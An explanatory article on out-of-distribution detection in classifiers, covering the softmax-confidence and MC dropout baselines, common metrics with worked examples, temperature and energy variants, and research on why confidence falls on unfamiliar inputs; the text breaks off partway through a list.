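# Softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout as baselines for out-of-distribution detection, and why their results vary between studies

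## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine-learning model. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A skin-lesion classifier, for example, can choose only among the lesion types in its training images, even when it is given an image of something else. An OOD detector computes a score for each input, high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and flags the input when the score falls below a threshold.

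Researchers who propose a new detector nearly always compare it with one or both of two baselines. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) runs the network many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and computes an uncertainty score from the outputs, which takes more computation than MSP. Published results for the same baseline often differ between studies.

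### Silent errors

A classifier can only answer with a class from its list, so it misclassifies every input whose true class is missing (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023, *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*). Higher accuracy on the known classes does not prevent this. The harm from a wrong answer depends on the probability the classifier assigns to it, because a low probability lets a person or a fallback system step in.

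Classifiers often assign a high probability to their predictions on inputs unlike their training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier gave its predicted digit a probability of 91% on average. They call such failures silent, and give the example of a medical model that diagnoses a difficult case with high confidence, so no doctor reviews it.

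The arithmetic of the last layer goes some way to explain this. The network produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the top logit rises from 2 to 5, its class gets 98%. The exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability, and the division makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one. The probabilities are nearly equal only when the logits are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that this is uncommon for OOD inputs.

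### What counts as in or out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source and classes as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another source, or from a class on which the model did not train. Each study makes this definition precise in its own way. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark collection for image classifiers, counts an image as OOD if its class is absent from the training classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps that rule, so a blurred photograph of a dog remains ID for a classifier with a dog class. Blur is a covariate shift, a change in appearance that doesn't change the correct label. But Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that what counts as an outlier under covariate shift is highly subjective.

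In practice, researchers treat one whole dataset as ID and another as OOD. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near OOD because both also show specific objects. Their far OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

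This sorting by content does not work on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 very diverse classes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, with the hard ones in the near group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that split. The convention is workable, but it makes "near OOD is harder" true on ImageNet by construction.

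Unknown inputs resemble the known classes to varying degrees. Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on pictures of the Viceroy butterfly, which is not an ImageNet class, and every classifier labelled more than half of them as the Monarch, a similar-looking species that is an ImageNet class. When they grouped unknown classes by the confidence each classifier gave them, detection fell to near chance on the hardest group. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes even closer overlap, called "adjacent" OOD, in which the same face may appear in both the in-distribution and OOD sets with a different expression. It warns that the usual near and far benchmarks offer too little assurance for applications with that much overlap.

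### Detection, misclassification and calibration

OOD detection is easy to confuse with two other tasks that use the same probabilities.

Misclassification detection looks for errors on familiar inputs, such as a sloppy 3 that a digit classifier reads as an 8. It can use the same metrics as OOD detection. *Average of Pruning* (2023) explains that the tasks differ in which inputs should get low scores: OOD inputs in OOD detection, and misclassified ID inputs in misclassification detection. These aims can conflict. A low score on the sloppy 3 improves a method's result in misclassification detection but worsens it in OOD detection, because the 3 is an ID input. Jaeger and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in OOD benchmarks, because most authors say they want to catch the classifier's failures but then measure something else.

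Which method performs best also depends on the task. In the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, scores from the OOD literature did best on far OOD data, while plain softmax scores beat them widely on covariate shifts. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. An unmodified single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, where the model abstains on its least certain inputs and is scored on its errors on the rest. A deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks, clearly outperformed it on far OOD detection.

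A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. Calibration has little to do with detection, which depends on how the scores order the inputs. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and outputs 80% for every input is perfectly calibrated on that data, but its score cannot separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. Squaring every score would ruin good calibration, but it would not change the order of the inputs, so detection would be unaffected.

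### Ambiguity and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. One is that the input is ambiguous, like a pen stroke halfway between a 4 and a 9. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *JUCAL* (2026) attributes to randomness in the data, such as label noise, or to class overlap. More examples of the same kind do not reduce it, though measuring an additional feature might. The other reason is a lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. A photograph of a truck is not ambiguous, but a digit classifier may have no good answer for it because the training data contained no trucks. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data is added.

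Both inputs could produce the same softmax output, say 50% for one digit and 50% for another, so a single output can't distinguish them. Methods such as MC dropout are appealing because they collect many outputs for each input and measure how much they differ. Hofman and colleagues note that OOD detection has become a common proxy test for the quality of epistemic uncertainty estimates, because an input from a distribution the model wasn't trained on is a prototypical case of missing knowledge, and a good estimate should be higher for it.

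The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely firm. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use each term for several different mathematical quantities. "Epistemic uncertainty", for example, can refer to a quantity based on density, information or variance, and these need not agree. They also argue that it is misleading to claim, as researchers often do, that only epistemic uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. A score labelled "epistemic" is an estimate, and according to their analysis it is sometimes very inaccurate.

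### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

The three most common metrics in the literature all evaluate detection as binary classification. Here, ID is the positive class, so a true positive is an ID input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts.

Take four ID inputs with scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs with scores of 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so one can compute it by counting pairs. The four ID and four OOD inputs form 16 pairs. The ID input at 0.99 scores higher than all four OOD inputs, those at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than three each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than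 two. The ID input therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs. Lower is better. With only four ID inputs, 95% means all of them, so the threshold must be 0.60. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.97 and 0.70, so FPR95 is two out of four, or 50%. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the ID input at 0.60 had scored 0.80, FPR95 would have fallen to 25%, while AUROC would have risen only from 75% to 81%.

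AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are truly ID, and recall is the share of all ID inputs accepted. Going down the list from the top score, the detector reaches its four ID inputs at precisions of 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6. Their average, a common way to approximate the area, is 77%. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of ID inputs in the test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that a random detector scores roughly the share of positives, so it gets an AUPR of about 99% on a test set that is 99% ID. *GOLD* (2025) recommends AUPR as more realistic than AUROC when OOD inputs are few, but this helps little unless OOD, the rare class, is the positive one. Many authors do count OOD as positive, which changes FPR95 and AUPR but not AUROC.

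Zhang and colleagues found that the MSP of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet had an AUROC of 85% for far OOD and 76% for near OOD. On CIFAR-100, where they had sorted the OOD sets by content, a smaller network scored lower on far OOD (78%) than on near OOD (80%), so plainly different images are not always easier to detect.

AUROC also ignores how far apart the two groups' scores are. A detector that gives every ID input 0.9 and every OOD input 0.1 has an AUROC of 100%, and so does one that gives them 0.501 and 0.499. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) would rather deploy the first detector, because its threshold can move a long way without causing errors.

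### What a score means in use

Benchmarks often contain at least as many OOD inputs as ID inputs, but a working system may receive very few. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40% with its threshold at the 95% mark.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

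Of the 555 flags, 60 are correct, or about one in nine. On 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD inputs, the same detector would raise 3,250 flags, and 3,000 of them would be correct.

A better detector at the same threshold barely improves the odds that a flagged input is OOD. A detector with an FPR95 of zero would catch all 100 OOD inputs but still flag 495 ID inputs, because the 95% rule fixes that number in advance. To reduce false alarms, the operator has to lower the threshold, which lets more OOD inputs through. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed input would do and how much effort a needless check would take, so it can't be determined from a benchmark. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a safety-critical design choice.

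### Why a method needs a baseline

An AUROC of 85% means little on its own, because it depends on the classifier, the ID data and the OOD data as well as on the detection score. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the AUROC of MSP alone ranges from 76% to 91%. A new method therefore needs to be compared with a simple baseline on the same trained network and the same images. MSP is a suitable baseline because it needs no extra training and no second run of the network.

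Small details in how a baseline is run can distort the comparison. Jaeger and colleagues found one when they stored logits at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision to save disk space. When a classifier is confident, many of its top probabilities then round to exactly 1, so inputs that had a clear order become tied. The default 32-bit precision caused the same problem. For a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of MSP for misclassification detection was 94.9% at 64 bits, 85.9% at 32 bits and 69.3% at 16 bits, with the same network and images. A method that scored 90% would appear to beat the 32-bit baseline by about four points, even though it is about five points worse than the 64-bit one.

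Tuning can also bias the comparison. Many newer detectors have adjustable settings, and Zhang and colleagues list several earlier studies that used the test images to choose them. This inflates the scores of those detectors but not of MSP, which has no settings to adjust.

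## How does the maximum softmax probability work as a detector, and what did the first tests find?

To score an input with the maximum softmax probability, one runs the classifier once and keeps the probability of its top class. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the largest of which is z_max,

MSP = exp(z_max) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Logits of (4, 1, 0) have exponentials of about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so MSP is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94. For the earlier example, (2, 1, 0), MSP is about 0.67. With a threshold λ of 0.8, the detector would accept the first input as ID and flag the second as OOD.

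A sensible value for λ depends on the classifier. MSP cannot fall below 1/n, because the n probabilities sum to one and the largest is at least their average. *Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification* (2026) tries thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 on a four-class problem, where the minimum MSP is 0.25, so the threshold of 0.2 can never flag anything. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is 0.001. Researchers therefore usually set λ from the scores of ID inputs, for instance at the value that accepts 95% of them.

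Detection depends on the order of the scores, so better calibration doesn't necessarily help and can even hurt. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning, a calibration method that replaces each confidence with one of, say, ten values, lowered the AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The paper attributes the drop to this rounding, which gives many inputs the same score.

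### Temperature can change the ranking

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal but doesn't change the predicted class. It can change how MSP ranks the inputs when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two, because two-class MSP depends only on the gap between the logits. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, state that temperature scaling improves calibration without changing the ranking of MSP, but the claim about ranking holds in general only for two classes.

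| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3, −10) | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| B | (5, 2, 2) | 0.91 | 0.40 |

B looks more familiar at T = 1, and A does at T = 10. The reason is easier to see after dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of the largest logit:

MSP = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−gap / T) over the other classes)

Here "gap" is how far a class's logit lies below the top one. At T = 1, A's runner-up has a gap of 2 and adds 0.135 to the sum, while its third class has a gap of 15 and adds almost nothing. B's two rivals each have a gap of 3 and add 0.050 each, for a total of 0.100, so B has the smaller sum and the higher MSP. At T = 10, A's distant class adds a significant amount, and A's sum is 0.82 + 0.22 = 1.04. B's sum is 0.74 + 0.74 = 1.48, so A now has the higher MSP.

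*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the same formula and gives another three-class example of a reversal. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, looked at the logits of a DenseNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10. A photograph of a dog had its top logit for "dog", another close behind for "cat", and much lower ones for unrelated classes such as "truck", a pattern similar to A. An OOD image also had one large logit, but the rest were close together, as in B. At very high temperatures, MSP ranks inputs by the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 8.5 for A and 3 for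 B, so a high temperature should help separate images like these.

Raising the temperature improved detection in the ODIN tests, with little further gain above about 100. The full ODIN method combines a high temperature with a small change to the pixels that raises the top probability, usually by more for ID images. On CIFAR-10 against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. But its settings were chosen using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, which plain MSP did not need. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* studies a different task, abstaining on likely errors, and predicts that changing the temperature will usefully reorder only a vanishingly small share of inputs.

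Plain MSP uses a softmax temperature of T = 1. Temperature scaling can change the order in which MSP ranks inputs, so benchmarks such as OpenOOD list it as a separate detector.

### Entropy, maximum logit and energy

Three close variants use the same logits and also need only one run of the network.

- Softmax entropy is H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ), where the p's are the softmax probabilities. Low entropy means familiar.
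- Maximum logit is z_max itself, without the softmax. A high value means familiar.
- Energy is E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)). Low energy means familiar, so researchers often reverse its sign.

The table gives all four scores for the logits used so far, with natural logarithms.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.274 | 4 | −4.07 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.832 | 2 | −2.41 |
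| (5, 3, −10) | 0.88 | 0.365 | 5 | −5.13 |
| (5, 2, 2) | 0.91 | 0.367 | 5 | −5.09 |

MSP and entropy rank (4, 1, 0) as the most familiar of the four, while maximum logit and energy rank it third. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, so it ranks (5, 3, −10) as very slightly more familiar than (5, 2, 2), while MSP ranks them in the opposite order. With two classes, entropy and MSP always produce the same order.

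Maximum logit and energy also keep something that the softmax throws away. If one adds 10 to every logit in (4, 1, 0), MSP and entropy do not change, but the maximum logit rises to 14 and the energy falls to −14.07. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, put the relation in one line:

log MSP = z_max + E

For (4, 1, 0), that is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07. They argue that ID inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel in MSP. They compare a CIFAR-10 image, which has an MSP of 1.0 and a sign-reversed energy of 11.19, with a house-number image, which has 0.99 and 7.11. The wider gap in energy makes it easier to set a threshold, but it isn't evidence of a better ranking, because MSP already puts these two images in the right order.

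The test results are better evidence, though mixed. With a WideResNet (another image network) trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%, but raised average AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the texture images, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, even though FPR95 improved.

The maximum logit should help most when a classifier has many similar classes. Suppose two dog breeds get logits of 10 and every other class gets a logit near zero. MSP is then about 0.5 although the picture is plainly of a dog, while the maximum logit is still high. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) tested this on networks trained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with roughly 22,000 classes, using photographs of species outside those classes as OOD inputs. For a residual network,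 the mean AUROC was 54.6% with MSP and 63.2% with the maximum logit. Both are low, and on mammals the maximum logit was slightly worse than MSP for two of the three networks.

### The tests of 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced MSP as a baseline and tested it on images, text and speech. Their networks were small by later standards. The MNIST classifier had three fully connected layers of 256 units and trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a 40-layer wide residual network for 50 epochs, with mirrored and cropped copies of the images. The OOD images were random noise or came from other datasets, such as the SUN collection of scenes.

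Several of the text classifiers were even simpler. A linear model on averaged word vectors classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with product reviews and professional film reviews as OOD inputs. Another linear model sorted newsgroup posts by subject. Hendrycks and Gimpel left five of the 20 subjects out of training and used them as OOD inputs, so the unfamiliar posts came from the same source as the familiar ones. They also left out some subjects when training on Reuters news stories. A recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, labelled parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, with tweets and weblogs as OOD inputs.

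| Training data | OOD data | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST (printed letters) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
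| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire word tagging | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire word tagging | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

MSP did better than chance in every test, and by a wide margin on most of the image pairs. It did worst on the weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as atypically close to the training text. But closeness in topic or source does not fully explain the results, since the held-out Reuters subjects were much easier to detect than the held-out newsgroups.

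In the speech tests, a recurrent network predicted phones, the basic sounds of speech, from English recordings. MSP had an AUROC of 98% to 100% when the OOD recordings contained background noise from places such as airports and restaurants, and 85% when they were in Chinese. The network also had a "blank" output, which it predicted with high confidence most of the time. This hid the difference between normal and abnormal speech, so Hendrycks and Gimpel dropped the blank's logit before the softmax.

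The mean probabilities in the last column are averages over OOD inputs only, so they don't reliably show how well the detector works. The CIFAR-100 classifier had a lower mean MSP on scenes than the CIFAR-10 classifier, 56% against 72%, but also a lower AUROC. A classifier with 100 classes tends to be less confident about familiar images too, so a low score is weaker evidence that an image is OOD.

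### High confidence on noise, and a high AUROC

The MNIST network averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise, compared with 86% on the digits it misclassified. The AUROC for separating noise from digits was still 90%, because most digits scored even higher than the noise.

A made-up example gives the same two figures. Suppose five noise images score 0.80, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99, which average 0.91, and two real digits score 0.999 and 0.97. The first digit scores higher than all five noise images and the second scores higher than four, so the digit has the higher score in nine of the ten pairs and AUROC is 90%. A user who treated 0.9 as confident enough would accept three of the five noise images. Raising the threshold to 0.97 keeps both digits and accepts only one noise image.

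Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower at all is a separate question, which the arithmetic of AUROC does not answer.

### Detecting errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to separate correct predictions from wrong ones on familiar data. The AUROC was 97% for MNIST, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100, where the classifiers' error rates were 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7%. On the film reviews, the AUROC was 82%.

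These figures make the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. With errors as the positive class, AUPR on CIFAR-10 was 43%. This is far above the 5% of a random detector, but at that level many of the flagged predictions would still be correct. The wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 80%.

### What Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed

Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed that simple statistics of the softmax output are a "surprisingly effective" way to find errors and OOD inputs, and that every AUROC differed from chance with high statistical significance. They also said that softmax probabilities are not directly useful as confidence estimates. They presented the maximum softmax probability as a baseline and hoped that others would surpass it.

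In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested an "abnormality module" that outperformed maximum softmax probability (MSP) on MNIST and speech. They attached a decoder to the classifier, trained it to reconstruct the input, and then trained a small scoring network on clean and artificially distorted examples. Average AUROC rose from 93% with MSP to 100% on MNIST against five OOD datasets, and from 80% to 97% on speech. Unlike MSP, the module was trained on distorted inputs, though not on the kinds of noise used in the speech test.

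The second set of experiments also gives new figures for MSP. An MNIST classifier of the same size, trained together with a decoder, scored 87% against notMNIST, up from 85%, and 88% against Gaussian noise, down from 90%. The speech scores changed much more. Hendrycks and Gimpel replaced the recurrent network with a fully connected one that classified short slices of sound, and the score fell from 99% to 75% for airport noise and from 98% to 68% for restaurant noise. The noise hardly affected the new network's accuracy, raising its average error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and they concluded that the softmax output no longer held much useful information about the noise. MSP will tend to miss unfamiliar inputs that do not lower the classifier's confidence.

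The tables give one result per pair of datasets and no spread over repeated training runs, so readers cannot tell how much of the small MNIST difference is due to chance. The paper also describes its ID inputs in two ways, as all test examples and as only the correctly classified ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compute MSP on their own classifiers rather than copy the published numbers, to include data other than images, and to report accuracy along with AUROC and AUPR.

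### MSP as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have largely followed the first part of that advice. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) computed MSP and 20 other post-hoc detectors, which don't require retraining the classifier, on the same 56 ImageNet networks. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists MSP first among its baselines. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, uses MSP as the reference score, and one of the alternatives it tests replaces MSP with energy on the same trained network. The meat-freshness study treats MSP as the lightweight option. Energy and ODIN often had a higher AUROC in that study, but the best method varied with the network.

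The score is also used for tasks unlike the original one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses it as a baseline for models pretrained on tables of data. In that paper, the detector classifies a whole batch of rows at a time, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar batches.

MSP and its simple variants still have high false positive rates on current image networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models, including recent architectures, on three OOD datasets. MSP averaged 66.5%, and maximum logit, entropy and energy were all above 60%.

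MSP is harder to beat at finding a classifier's errors than at detecting OOD inputs. *VOLTA* (2026) calls MSP the simplest and most widely used baseline, and cites earlier findings that many detectors improve on it for OOD inputs but are worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Kalita and Singh tested a score that applies six mild changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Over 201 evaluations on clean images, it detected errors less well than MSP in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, it was 5.7 AUROC points worse and needed 8 to 15 times the computation. Their score was better than MSP at separating clean images from images altered to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of 83% compared with 37%. MSP did worse than guessing because the altered images tended to receive higher confidence.

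## Why does softmax confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs, and when does it stay high?

Ordinary training does not reward a classifier for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and the softmax has no built-in way to detect them. Even so, softmax confidence, meaning MSP or the entropy of the same output, usually scores well above the AUROC of about 50% expected from a measure with no information about familiarity. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, put the usual range at 75% to 99%, and note that methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only one to five points.

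One explanation for the fall in softmax confidence on unfamiliar images is how a trained network arranges its classes in the last layer, together with how those images activate the features that feed into that layer.

### Logits as lengths and angles

The last hidden layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, the features, which form a vector z. The output layer has a weight vector w for each class. Leaving aside a small constant called the bias, the logit of class k is

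logitₖ = |wₖ| × |z| × cos θₖ

where |wₖ| and |z| are the lengths of the two vectors and θₖ is the angle between them. The length of z shows how strongly the image activates the features, and the angles show how well its combination of features matches each class.

Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1, spread evenly in a plane at 120° to each other.

| Features | Length of z | Angles to the three weights | Logits | MSP |
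|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training image | 4 | 0°, 120°, 120° | (4, −2, −2) | 0.995 |
| Weak response | 2 | 0°, 120°, 120° | (2, −1, −1) | 0.91 |
| Turned towards class 2 | 4 | 50°, 70°, 170° | (2.57, 1.37, −3.94) | 0.77 |
| Turned out of the plane | 4 | 60°, 104°, 104° | (2, −1, −1) | 0.91 |

Halving the length of z halves every gap between the logits, just as a softmax temperature of 2 would. Turning z towards another class shrinks the gap to the runner-up, from 6 to 1.2 in this example. Turning z out of the plane leaves part of it matching none of the classes, so only half of its length contributes to the logits.

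Pearce and colleagues prove that a shorter z always lowers MSP, however the weights are arranged. A worse match with the top class reliably lowers MSP only when the weights are evenly spread, and even then the largest cosine alone doesn't determine MSP. The last row of the table has a lower top cosine than the row above it (0.50 against 0.64) but a higher MSP, because its features don't match any other class. For three classes, the proof treats rotations of z within the plane of the weight vectors separately from rotations out of it, so it doesn't cover comparisons between the two.

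An uneven arrangement of the weights can reverse the effect. Suppose the three weights point left, up and right. Features of length 1 that point right have an MSP of 0.67. If they turn 26° downwards, away from the only class they match, MSP rises to 0.70 because the logit for "up" falls faster than the logit for "right".

### Even spacing in trained networks

Training tends to produce the even arrangement because the loss is lowest when each class forms a tight cluster of features as far as possible from the others. With K classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors is then −1/(K − 1), an angle of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Pearce and colleagues proved this for equally common classes whose features form Gaussian clusters at a fixed distance from the origin. They then measured the last layers of several trained networks and found small biases, weights of similar length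 and angles close to these values. The angles matched less closely with many classes, because related classes, such as dog breeds, had weights pointing in somewhat similar directions.

One experiment tested whether the arrangement of last-layer weights matters by freezing them in different patterns in a small convolutional network, then training the rest of the network on three classes of MNIST digits. The OOD images came from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Accuracy was around 99.5% with every pattern, but AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect OOD images. This is good evidence that spacing matters, though it comes from one easy pair of datasets and three runs per pattern.

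### How unfamiliar images activate the features

Even spacing helps only if unfamiliar images produce shorter or less well-aligned vectors than familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues argue that they usually do, because a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its classes. A convolutional unit responds most strongly when a patch of the image matches its weights. An unfamiliar image contains few of the patterns that matter for the training classes, so the response tends to be weak, and the patterns it does contain rarely occur in the combinations found in training. In ResNet-18 networks, z tended to be shorter for OOD images and less closely aligned with its best-matching class.

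They also ran a much broader test of the filter idea. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it about 134 million (2²⁷) random images. The five most confident images for each digit were noisy, but all had features that resembled that digit. They judged the resemblance by eye, and the sample covers a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible images. Still, the top images would be unlikely to look like digits if confidence had nothing to do with familiarity.

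Depth seems to strengthen the filter. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, accuracy soon levelled off but AUROC improved significantly. They suggest this is because deeper units respond to larger parts of an image, and an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain a whole matching part than a matching edge.

### Scaling an input up

Softmax confidence can stay high on some unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number gives a ReLU network almost total confidence in its prediction. ReLU networks, which include most common image classifiers of that period, use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

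Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there for good. In that region,

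logitₖ = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. As α grows, the constants aₖ stop mattering, and the class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to α. MSP therefore approaches 1.

The proof fails if two classes have identical vₖ in that final region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Raising the softmax temperature does not prevent the problem, because it divides the gaps by a fixed number while α can grow without limit.

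The length-and-angle account gives the same result. Scaling up the input lengthens z roughly in proportion and leaves the angles almost unchanged. If the third vector in the table had a length of 40 instead of 4, the gap between the top two logits would be 12 and MSP would be 0.99999, even though its features would match class 1 no better.

### Bounded pixel values

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and an image cannot be scaled up forever. Pearce and colleagues go further and consider the familiar two-dimensional diagrams of overconfident networks a poor guide to networks that classify photographs. In two dimensions, the easiest way to make an outlier is to move a training point further out, and the inputs are so simple that the network has nothing to filter. Pearce and colleagues also doubt that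 a digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD.

Confidence can still be high when pixel values stay within the permitted range, however. Hein and colleagues took random noise images and scaled each one up until the network was 99.9% confident. They then lowered every value above the permitted maximum to that maximum, which made the images valid again. Ordinary networks trained on four datasets were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images. But these are odd images. At the CIFAR-10 network's median scaling factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values would reach the maximum, leaving the image almost white.

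The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC fell from 83% on smoothed noise to 3.5% when Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise to raise the network's confidence. Mean MSP reached 100%, and the detector ranked nearly all the noise as more familiar than real images. Pearce and colleagues limit their claims to OOD images that nobody has selected or altered to fool the network. The theorem doesn't establish much about how often MSP fails on such images, but an operator who expects deliberate attacks cannot assume that all inputs will be of this kind.

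### Where the missing AUROC points go

Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of failure contributes on ordinary benchmarks. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets, with the other four as OOD data, and considered these causes:

- Saturation: the ties that arise when top probabilities round to exactly 1.
- Extrapolation: an OOD image lands far from the boundaries between classes, where confidence is high, although no training images lie there.
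- Class ambiguity: some familiar images have low confidence for good reason, so low confidence is weaker evidence that an image is OOD.
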